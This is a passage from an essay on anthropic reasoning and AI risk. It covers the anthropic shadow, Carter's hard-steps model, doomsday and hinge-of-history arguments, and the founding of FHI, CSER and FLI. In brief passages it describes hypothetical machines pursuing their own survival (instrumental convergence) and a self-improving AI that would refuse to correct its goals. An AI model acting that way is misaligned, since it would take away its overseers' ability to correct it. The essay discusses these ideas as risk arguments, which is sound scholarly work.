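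Thomas mentions this use of SIA but does not depend on it. Thomas thinks we should be able to reason about ordinary chances without first having a theory of what to believe when you have no idea who you are. A follower of SSA could still object that there are no Martians, and that adding Jill to the story changes the reference class. This seems a fair description of the disagreement but a weak defence of the shadow, since our estimate of volcanic risk should hardly depend on whether Mars has inhabitants. Anyone who uses SIA to escape the doomsday argument cannot also appeal to the shadow.

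Doubts about the anthropic shadow had circulated earlier among effective altruists. The EA Forum's page on the topic lists a June 2022 post called "Against Anthropic Shadow".

If Thomas is right, our survival is as reassuring about natural hazards as it first appeared. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed to estimate its annual risk of natural extinction. That record supports a risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. They worried that a selection effect might distort the result, but Thomas argues that it does not. Thomas also finds that Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to reason from planet formation. The 13.7 billion years that our region of space has lasted are enough to set a 95 per cent lower limit of about 4.5 billion years on the average time between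 catastrophes, compared with their 2.5 billion.

### Why the record gives no probability for AI

Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the risks that humans create, and say that we can generally learn little about such risks from the deep past. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology. Their list of cosmic dangers includes "a hostile space-colonizing robot race", but that means machines that reach us from elsewhere, not ones we build.

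Both calculations need a long series of periods in which the danger was present. Earth has been exposed to asteroids and volcanoes for billions of years but never to superintelligence, so there is no frequency to correct. Counting the years since capable AI systems appeared would not help much. If the annual risk were constant, five years of survival would favour a risk of 1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by only about 1.6 to 1. The risk is also unlikely to be constant, because the systems change every year.

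Thomas's result bears on one step in the usual argument for worrying about technology, the claim that natural hazards are small. If past survival is good evidence, natural hazards are as small as they look, which Bostrom had left open in 2002. But this does not settle how large technological hazards are.

### From evolved brains to artificial ones

Selection effects also bear on whether people can build human-level AI at all. Moravec argued in 1976 that evolved intelligence should give us great confidence that we can, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, we probably can too before long.

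*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examined the argument in detail. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, also gave a talk on it called *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* In the slides, he says that AI could bring extreme prosperity, but also instability, conflict and human extinction, so it matters whether it is likely by 2040, by 2100 or only by 3000. Researchers did use anthropic reasoning here, but to assess whether people could build AI, not whether it would be dangerous.

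Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, if blind evolution could find a design for intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use. This version works only if there is independent reason to think that engineers are good at such problems. In the second, engineers could repeat evolution inside a computer.

To see whether that was practical, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time, including about 10²⁴ in insects. They calculated that simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though their inputs imply a lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. At the rate ordinary computers were then improving, a century of progress would multiply that speed by about 10¹⁵, which is still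 not enough.

Engineers trying to produce intelligence could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution also shaped immune systems and digestion, kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and often selected against bigger brains because they used too much energy. Shulman and Bostrom thought avoiding this waste might reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, and found no good basis for choosing between these figures.

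Both versions also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In a large enough universe it still arises somewhere, and everyone able to ask how likely it was lives on a planet where it did. So we can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence is easy or almost impossible to evolve. If evolution did need that much luck, a faithful simulation of it would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, however fast the computer.

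### Carter's hard steps

Carter had argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival is evidence of how long evolution would typically take to produce a civilisation on a planet like ours if its star never burned out. On Earth it took roughly half of the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. If the typical time were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if the two times were about equal, because the processes that govern evolution have nothing to do with those that govern stars. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets like ours would then never produce a civilisation, and the rare exceptions would tend to do so fairly late in the time available.

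He attributed the difficulty to a few critical steps, now usually called hard steps. A hard step is one that evolution must complete to reach intelligence, but that would usually take longer than the time available on the planet. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ.

This leads to a surprising prediction about timing. Hanson explained it with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time as each other, because anyone who spent ten hours on one of them has already failed. Successful histories with n hard steps look as if someone had dropped n points at random onto the time available. Those points divide it into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so if the planet is habitable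 for a total time T:

average time of step r = r × T / (n + 1)

The gap between the last hard step and the end of habitability has the same average length as the earlier gaps. Dividing the time evolution took by the time left therefore gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. In 1983 Carter thought Earth had about five billion years left, which suggested one or two steps. He proposed the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain as those steps.

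Later climate models suggested that the Sun will make Earth too hot in only about a billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) therefore raised his estimate of the number of unlikely steps in evolution to between four and eight, with five as the best fit if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars. His six steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and civilisation. The fairly even spacing of the fossil dates only weakly supports the model, because the model allows each date to vary by about as much as the average gap.

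Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Carter had ruled out a short typical time for intelligent life to evolve because he could not think of anything that would have delayed us. Mills and colleagues suggest that a lack of oxygen did, since Earth's air had too little for animals during most of its history. Carter had considered oxygen in 2007 and thought it was probably a product of evolution, and perhaps of one of the hard steps.

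Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step must be improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. The first successful lineage may have taken all the available space, or other lineages may have died out without trace. Biologists long thought that only one line of complex cells had turned captured bacteria into organs for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. They then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Scientists know of only three such species, and if these had died out long ago, nobody would know that the step had happened a second time.

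They do not claim to have refuted Carter, and it is hard to decide between his view and theirs from the history of a single planet. Finding life that began independently elsewhere would help, as it would with the Great Filter.

### The argument under SIA and SSA

Shulman and Bostrom found that the self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. If intelligence arises on most planets with life rather than on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there should be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, and SIA multiplies the odds in favor of this view by that amount. Even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against this view would make no practical difference.

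They note, however, that if intelligence usually arose very quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took more than four billion years, so SIA may favour a moderate level of difficulty. The absence of visible alien civilisations would normally make SIA favour a filter still ahead of us, but the possibility of simulated observers complicates that inference. They also recognise that some readers will object to drawing such a confident conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The presumptuous philosopher made the same kind of claim about physics, and readers who found that absurd have little reason to accept this one.

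Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class contains only intelligent beings, every member will find that evolution produced it, so this finding cannot help observers judge whether intelligence is hard to evolve. They can still use facts they were not bound to discover. The most useful are cases in which abilities evolved separately outside our own line of descent.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. These cases suggest that once animals had simple nervous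 systems, fairly complex intelligence was not very hard to evolve.

The evidence has limits. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the lucky step may have happened before their lineages split. Their brains might also work in ways that cannot extend to human-level thought, just as chess programs of the time could beat people at chess but do little else. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though that may be because humans drove close rivals to extinction.

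Carter's model provides some evidence about the later period. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only about 21 per cent of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. That share falls as the number of steps rises, so under this model there cannot have been hundreds. The model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If Mills and colleagues are right, this evidence is weaker, but so is Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is rare.

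Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA removes most of the selection-effect objection and that SSA, combined with the biological evidence, removes some of it. Their conclusion is reasonable. The objection also matters less than it first seems, because a hard step in evolution makes AI difficult only if engineers have to repeat it. For example, even if the origin of life was a one-in-10²⁰ accident, that would not make a program any harder to write.

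### What AI progress to 2026 has settled

Engineers have since answered much of the question directly by building AI systems that, by 2026, could write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems. Evidence from octopuses and crows is therefore no longer needed to show that machines can do demanding intellectual work. These systems still did worse than people at some kinds of work, so they may not have met Shulman and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI, which requires matching people in virtually every domain.

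Developers got there by training large neural networks, at first mostly on human writing, using far less computation than even the lowest estimate for simulating evolution. Moravec and Chalmers were therefore largely right about what engineers could do, and Shulman and Bostrom were right to doubt that simulating evolution would be a practical way to do it.

This success is also some evidence that workable designs for intelligence are not extraordinarily rare, which counts against a hard step in the development of the brain. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the systems learned from the writing of humans, who were already intelligent. It also doesn't show whether the origin of life or of complex cells was a hard step, so Carter could still be right that civilisations are very rare.

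## Anthropic arguments against the importance of AI risk

Several writers have used anthropic reasoning to argue against concerns about AI. If humanity survives and spreads through space, trillions of people may live after us. Anyone who thinks that the arrival of AI will determine what happens to all of them must also think that some people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Under SSA, the prior probability of this is very low. If n people will ever live, your prior chance of being among the m most influential is m/n, just as a randomly chosen resident of Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there.

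The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". He thought that if humanity acted wisely for the next few centuries, it would get past its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. A related view, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that the first superintelligence will fix the values that govern the rest of the future, whether those are its own or those of whoever controls it.

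### Mogensen's second doomsday argument

In *Doomsday rings twice*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) applies SSA to a person's importance instead of their birth rank. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to them would make to the value of human history. Someone who could lower the risk of extinction is therefore important even if they never try.

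Suppose 10 billion people live through the dangerous period, and nobody before or after them is as important. Humanity either dies out in this period or survives it, in which case many more people live in total.

| | Humanity dies out soon | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 100 billion | 100 trillion |
| Share who are as important as we are | 10% | 0.01% |
| Probability from ordinary evidence | 5% | 95% |
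| Probability after taking account of our importance | 98.1% | 1.9% |

A random person is a thousand times as likely to be as important as we are if humanity dies out soon, so the probability of early extinction rises just as it did for birth rank.

Mogensen argues that we can either accept that extinction is likely or conclude that we are not important after all, because almost nothing we do could change the risk. At the end of *Doomsday rings twice* he leans towards the second response and compares us to triceratops watching the asteroid fall. Someone who agreed with him could still think AI very dangerous, but would doubt that research or regulation could make much difference.

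He also considers that our time might be ordinary because the risk will stay about as high as it is now. This would be little comfort, because at a constant 15 per cent per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 450 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 3,000.

SIA cancels the original doomsday argument, but Mogensen thinks it cannot cancel his. On his account, SIA makes large populations more probable, but you also know that you are "here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether human history is short or long. Under SSA, you are more likely to be that person if the population is small, which exactly offsets the effect of SIA. Your birth rank then adds nothing, because being here now already implies that you were born before anyone who will exist only if humanity survives. But being here now does not imply anything about how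 important you are, so Mogensen concludes that your importance is new evidence, which SIA cannot cancel because its effect has already been offset.

This last step seems to be a mistake. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being important is one in ten however long humanity lasts, so learning that you are important favours neither future. Likewise, if humanity dies out early in one of 20 worlds, and each world has 10 billion people with our importance, then 95 per cent of those people live in worlds where humanity survives. A follower of SIA should therefore keep the original 5 per cent estimate of extinction.

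People who reject SIA still face the argument. For them, evidence that we can reduce the danger from AI makes extinction more probable, because it is also evidence that we are important. To bring that probability back down to 5 per cent, they would need other evidence that favours survival by a thousand to one.

### MacAskill's low prior

Mogensen asked what our importance would imply about the future, whereas his colleague William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, asks whether we should believe we are so important. He measures influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. How influential we are affects when altruists should spend their money. At a real return of 5 per cent, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so there is a case for waiting unless present opportunities are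 unusually good.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of an astronomical number. Even if only 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of this is 1 in 100 million.

MacAskill calls the claim that we are among the most influential people in history "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but a perfect order makes people suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. He thinks people who seem to be among the most influential in history should likewise suspect their reasoning. People notice the events around them more than those of other centuries, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. MacAskill adds that a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance favours its hypothesis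 by only about 3 to 1, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI deserve much more weight than that.

He had made a rough calculation in an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), starting with a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century. If it were, we would expect to see signs of it. But people who lived through the birth of Christianity, the industrial revolution or the world wars might have seen similar signs, so he supposed that such signs appear in one ordinary century in a hundred. Seeing them therefore raises the probability about a hundredfold, to about 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he said felt "very made-up".

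MacAskill also argues that influence grows with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most threats to humanity, so they would have done better to leave their money to us. Our successors will probably know far more than we do, so we should leave ours to them. This argument works only if our successors can still act on what they know, which they won't be able to do if AI permanently sets the future's values this century.

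### Replies to MacAskill

Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, replied in the comments on the 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the prior. He thought the prior should be lower for later centuries, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or an AI locks in its values, no later century can be the decisive one.

To illustrate, Ord supposed that every period has the same unknown chance of such an event. If all values of that chance are equally plausible beforehand, then after n periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is:

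1 / (n + 2)

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of roughly 1 in 2,000 for this century. But Ord thought we should count lives instead of years. By his estimate, about one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history, and the probability rises to about 5 per cent. A slightly different prior, which he preferred, halves both probabilities.

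MacAskill objected that, by the same rule, the first human should have assigned a 50 per cent chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether one starts counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the first cities. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in during the next century.

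Ord is right that the prior should fall over time, but MacAskill's point about the starting date means that the exact figure of 5 per cent is unreliable. Another commenter noted that an evenly spread prior would also have made it extremely unlikely that life would reach the Moon during humanity's first million years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a related problem. MacAskill's prior assumes that humanity will survive and become enormous, which people who fear extinction do not take for granted. If N is the unknown number of people still to live, in millions, the probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, not 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000,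 to the probability. MacAskill's method gives 1 in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are to come.

The table shows how strongly the evidence would have to favour each claim to raise its probability to 10 per cent.

| Claim | Prior | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of 100 trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million to 1 |
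| This is the most influential century (MacAskill's post) | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 to 1 |
| We are among the million most influential people still to live (Mogensen) | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 to 1 |
| A decisive event happens this century, counting centuries (Ord) | 1 in 2,000 | about 220 to 1 |
| A decisive event happens this century, counting lives (Ord) | 1 in 20 | about 2 to 1 |

Ord's and MacAskill's priors differ partly because Ord's is for an event that might be beyond anyone's control, while MacAskill's is for our influence over the future. So someone could accept Ord's 5 per cent and still agree with MacAskill that we can do little about the event.

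MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in some ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. Even at 2 per cent a year, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly argued in 2021 that even if humanity takes another 100,000 years to start settling the galaxy, we still live remarkably close to the beginning of that process, given that the galaxy is billions of years old. These facts make it much more plausible that the decisive period is near. MacAskill was not persuaded because they do not favour this century over one a thousand years from now, and we need evidence about AI itself to choose between the two.

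### Counting years and counting people

In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer made a simpler version of the argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He supposed that our species will last 300,000 years. A life of 100 years covers about 0.03 per cent of that (deBoer wrote 0.33 per cent), so he thought it unlikely that any given person's lifetime includes the most important period in history. He also thought that people naturally overrate the importance of their own times, and named Yudkowsky, Altman and Musk as examples.

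Scott Alexander, another of the writers he named, replied that September in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, arguing that the right way to measure history depends on what causes the event in question.

| What to count | Example of a suitable event | Share that falls within a present-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The life of the greatest playwright | about 7% |
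| Technical and economic progress | The most important invention | about 15% |

The chance of an asteroid strike does not depend on how many people are alive, but great playwrights are more likely to appear when there are more people. About 7 per cent of all humans ever born are alive now, a figure deBoer mentioned but did not use in his calculation. For inventions, Alexander roughly estimates 15 per cent, based on proportional growth in output and productivity. AI is an invention that nobody could have built in the Stone Age, so deBoer's 0.03 per cent has almost no bearing on it.

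If humanity ended tomorrow, 7 per cent of everyone ever born would have been alive to see it, so being one of them would be no great coincidence. But the 7 per cent figure is not a forecast. Humanity might last for millions of years, and Alexander admits he does not know how to turn the figure into a probability of catastrophe in our lifetime. Ord's rule is one way to do it, if one accepts his assumptions.

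Alexander's best point is that evidence can easily overturn a low prior. The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 per cent, but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. Raising 0.05 per cent to 99 per cent takes evidence of about 200,000 to 1, and seeing the sign provides it. Evidence is that strong if you would almost never see it when the hypothesis was false.

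The evidence that AI makes our time unusually important is stronger than it was when MacAskill and deBoer wrote, though still not conclusive. In 2024 deBoer described AI systems as mainly producing mediocre student essays and logos for fantasy football teams. By 2026 they were proving new theorems. People in earlier centuries also had reasons to think their times momentous, but none of them had machines that could do this, so MacAskill's estimate that such evidence appears in one ordinary century in a hundred now looks too high. The new evidence supports the claim that a great change is coming much more than the claim that we can control it.

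The LessWrong post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* applies the Copernican idea to our species instead of our century, and assumes that humanity is a typical civilisation. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if most civilisations destroy themselves, the same assumption suggests that humanity will too.

### Pereira's argument from being human

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) argues that if superintelligent minds were ever going to be common, we should expect to be one of them.

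Pereira starts from the problem that humans are already unusual. Many animals are probably conscious, and they vastly outnumber us, so a random conscious being would almost certainly not be human. He proposes giving each moment of experience a weight proportional to the size of the mind that has it, so that a human counts for much more than a mouse. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. He suggests that the weights might come from integrated information theory, which tries to quantify consciousness.

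By "superintelligent" he means an AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. If anyone creates one such AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, their minds will make up most of all conscious experience.
3. Such minds probably do not make up most conscious experience, because ours should be fairly typical.

He concludes that we will probably not create superintelligence. He considers the objection that future computers might mostly run simulations of people like us, but thinks such simulations would be too limited to outweigh the superintelligent minds. He also rejects Searle's view that no digital computer could be conscious, and points out that even if Searle were right, a machine built more like a brain could be conscious.

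The third premise is the weakest. It requires a reference class of all conscious beings, and Pereira chose the weighting because it would make humans typical, though he admits nobody knows whether it does. Someone who accepts SIA can also reject the premise, because applying SIA with the same weights cancels the shift, as it does in the doomsday argument.

For someone who accepts all three premises, being human could be very strong evidence against superintelligence. If human minds would make up half of all experience without superintelligence but only a billionth of it with superintelligence, then being human is evidence against superintelligence by a factor of 500 million. No forecast based on trends in computing could outweigh that, though meeting a conscious superintelligence would. Advances short of superintelligence would be only weak evidence against the argument, since Pereira allows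 that we might build human-level AI and get no further.

Even then, we could infer little about safety from the argument. Pereira does not know what would prevent superintelligence, and one possibility he mentions is that we destroy ourselves first. The argument also does not apply to machines that are not conscious.

### Expected influence on the far future

Some people who work on AI risk argue that even a small chance of shaping the far future is worth taking, because so many lives depend on it. The doomsday argument weakens this case too. If a long future would contain a thousand times as many people as a short one, the argument divides the odds of the long future by a thousand, which cancels the increase in how much good we could do. If attempts to influence the far future also have only a 1 per cent chance of working, they do about a hundredth as much expected good as helping people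 now.

This result depends on humanity being the only civilisation. If there are many civilisations, and the proportion that last is equally likely to be anything from none to all, the same calculation cuts the odds of a long future only about sixfold. The far future would then still matter much more than the present, unless our attempts to influence it were very unlikely to work. Under SIA, the calculation does not reduce the odds at all.

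The simulation argument can also reduce our expected influence. In the 2019 post, MacAskill suggested that our descendants would be especially keen to simulate the most influential period in history, so people who seem to live in that period are more likely to be simulated. Simulated people probably have little effect on the far future, because their world may end soon and its makers can run another. If you were 99 per cent sure that you were simulated, and simulated people had no lasting influence, your expected influence would fall to a hundredth of what it seemed. Even then, it could still be large, because trillions of lives might be at stake. MacAskill gave the idea little weight and thought it more likely that some of the arguments for our importance were weak.

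He also did not conclude that people should stop working on extinction risks. He thought that even a 0.1 per cent chance that we live at the most influential time could justify spending significant resources on the actions that would be best if we do. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe also rests on the people alive today. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, regardless of how many people might have lived later.

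## The people and institutes that carried the arguments

Philosophers and cosmologists who had worked on anthropic reasoning helped found several of the institutes that made AI risk an academic subject. Their involvement does not show that anthropic reasoning convinced them AI was dangerous, since they could have taken up the two subjects for separate reasons. The order in which each founder took up the subjects and their own accounts of what led them to AI are better evidence.

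### From Carter to Bostrom

According to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, the argument first spread by word of mouth, from Carter to Leslie by way of Tipler, who might also have influenced Nielsen. Besides Gott, the physicist Stephen Barr and, later, Saar Wilf, a correspondent of Bostrom's, apparently found the argument independently. Since several people thought of it on their own, it would probably have reached futurists even without Tipler.

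Bostrom knew both published versions by the time he was a graduate student. He dealt with Leslie's in a 1996 paper and criticised Gott's in a 1997 paper. He objected that Gott ignored other evidence, and pointed out that long-lasting things are more likely to be there when we look. Suppose a wall will stand for either 10 or 50 years of a particular century. Someone who visits on a random date in that century is five times as likely to find it standing if it lasts 50 years, so finding it there is evidence for the longer span.

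Leslie hoped the argument would make people more careful. Bostrom suggests that in practice this might mean nuclear disarmament, an early-warning system for meteors, caution with particle experiments, and preparation for nanotechnology weapons. He does not include AI among his examples, although Leslie's book had discussed it.

### Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom, who was born in Sweden in 1973, joined the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 while studying in London. Two years later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and less libertarian than the Extropians. Khatchadourian (2015) reports in his *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, that Bostrom's doctoral thesis centred on the doomsday argument and baffled his advisers. Bostrom completed the thesis in 2000 under the title *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*.

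He was already writing about AI by then. In 1997 he estimated that computers would become powerful enough for human-level AI between 2004 and 2024, and predicted that people would probably build superior artificial intellects even if nobody could guarantee their safety. He began publishing on the two subjects within about a year of each other.

Khatchadourian traces Bostrom's interest in superintelligence to transhumanism, and Bostrom told him, "My background is transhumanism." On this account, Bostrom turned to extinction because so much was at stake, not because he thought it was near. His years of work on the doomsday argument, which is about human extinction, probably also helped draw him to the subject of his 2002 paper on existential risks, but the argument gave him no reason to single out AI.

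In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from James Martin, a technology millionaire who called this a "make or break century". *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history. The institute's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because FHI depended on academic grants. Its members had long discussed the danger from AI, but it was not yet a core part of their research.

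In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risks in general, with chapters on topics like bioengineering and nanotechnology. Many of those problems began to seem less compelling to him, while the chapter on AI kept growing. Eventually he pasted it into a new file, which became *Superintelligence* (2014). He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind spoke.

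The finished book uses anthropic reasoning in places, such as its discussion of what evolution can tell us about the difficulty of building AI. But its case that AI is dangerous rests on two theses about goals, neither of which depends on where or when observers exist. FHI had helped to formalise both from discussions already under way among people working on AI safety. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

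FHI also continued to study observation selection effects, which bore indirectly on AI. Sandberg says this work informed the 2019 estimate of the natural extinction rate, which supported the view that most extinction risk comes from human technology. That was a reason to study technology in general, but it could not show whether AI was more dangerous than engineered disease.

After the success of *Superintelligence*, FHI's funding rose substantially, and the institute had about 40 staff at its peak. Its largest team worked on AI governance. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

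### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Cambridge centre, known as CSER, began with a taxi ride that the philosopher Huw Price shared in Copenhagen in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price, who was about to move to Cambridge, introduced him to Martin Rees, and the three founded the centre in 2012.

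Rees had known of the doomsday argument, a form of anthropic reasoning, for about twenty years when he published *Our Final Century* in 2003. But he found the argument unconvincing, and Price says that Rees focuses most on biotechnology in his work on risk.

Price had spent a decade directing a research centre on time at the University of Sydney, according to CSER's *Huw Price*. He credits the conversation with Tallinn for bringing him into the field, though he was less pessimistic than Tallinn. In his view, human intelligence is the product of tight biological limits, such as the need for a brain to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy. Machines would not have these limits, so they may come to control the environment better than we do. He asks doubters which step in evolution, from fish to early mammals to humans, no machine could ever match. This reasoning also does not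 use our position as observers.

Tallinn used anthropic arguments only after he had become interested in the singularity. In *Why Now?*, a talk at the Singularity Institute's annual summit, Tallinn (2012) said he had been astonished by the idea that we seem to live just before machines transform the universe, and by the idea that this moment might not be special after all. He compared living at such a time to winning a lottery. If the odds were one in ten, you should be glad, but if they were one in 10⁶⁰, you should assume you have misunderstood the rules.

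MacAskill later responded to a similar improbability by doubting that our time is so important. Tallinn instead looked for a kind of universe in which such times are common. He supposed that superintelligences too far apart to exchange signals might simulate one another. To find interesting partners, they would search through the histories that could produce a superintelligence, simulating any shared past only once. If each history splits in two at each of ten steps, the search simulates one opening moment and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, final ones. About half of all the simulated moments then come at the last step, just before a superintelligence appears.

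This could explain why we find ourselves near a singularity, but it depends on a guess about what superintelligences want. It also assumes that they will exist, and is not evidence that they are dangerous. In the talk, Tallinn rejected the bleakest part of the simulation argument, the idea that nearly all civilisations die out before they can run simulations, as "unlikely, not to mention overly pessimistic". He also advised people to behave as though the world were real, because some of their copies would live in a real universe where their actions had lasting consequences.

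Tallinn gave different reasons for worrying about AI when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He compared humanity to a chief executive who gets more done by delegating but gives up control. Machines do not need air or a mild climate, so he feared that people could die out quickly if they lost control of the environment. When Hsu asked for the best arguments on the other side, one of Tallinn's answers resembled anthropic reasoning, because it involved a mind considering its place among other minds, and it made him slightly less worried. He said a new superintelligence might suspect that it was not the first, and so decide to be kind to weaker beings when this took little effort.

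### The Future of Life Institute

The cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and both had studied anthropic questions much earlier. Tegmark had worked with Bostrom on the risk of cosmic catastrophes in 2005. Aguirre's research covered the "multiverse" that some theories of the early universe predict, according to his biography for the Nobel Prize's *Nobel Week Dialogue*. In 2006, Tegmark, Aguirre, Rees and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a paper that used selection effects to help explain the amount of dark matter in the universe. Founders of two of the institutes had therefore worked together on anthropic reasoning years before either institute existed.

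Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre names that work as the reason for his concern about AI. In their introduction to a podcast interview with Tegmark, Wiblin and Harris (2022) credit a promise he made to stop complaining about problems without trying to fix them. They date it to 1 January 2015, which is too late to explain why he founded FLI the year before. In the interview, Tegmark himself argues from physics. He describes intelligence as information processing, which can happen in silicon as well as in brains, and says "we are not the most optimized quark blobs possible" for doing it.

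Aguirre told the podcast AXRP (2025) that when FLI began, human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away and was "pleasantly abstract" to think about. But he and his colleagues felt it was coming.

### Yudkowsky's route

Yudkowsky became concerned about AI risk without relying on the doomsday argument. He was writing about the singularity in 1998, and he objected to the doomsday argument when he discussed it the following year. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first hoping to bring about superintelligence sooner. He came to think the main difficulty was giving a machine the right goals. A machine that could improve its own design might become too powerful to correct, and it would have no reason to fix a mistake in its goals, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had.

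He later wrote about anthropic puzzles as problems about how a rational agent should make decisions. In a 2009 post on LessWrong, he imagined an experimenter who makes 20 copies of you and tosses a coin. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and two in red ones, and on tails the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room to approve a deal that gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red one.

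| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain or loss from the deal | +$12 | −$52 | |
| Chances before anyone wakes | 50% | 50% | −$20 |
| Chances after you wake in a green room | 90% | 10% | +$5.60 |

Before the experiment, you would want every copy to refuse. Once you wake in a green room, the usual calculation favors accepting, even though you already knew that some copies would. The puzzle matters for AI design because a program could easily have many copies, but it offers no evidence about whether AI will be dangerous.

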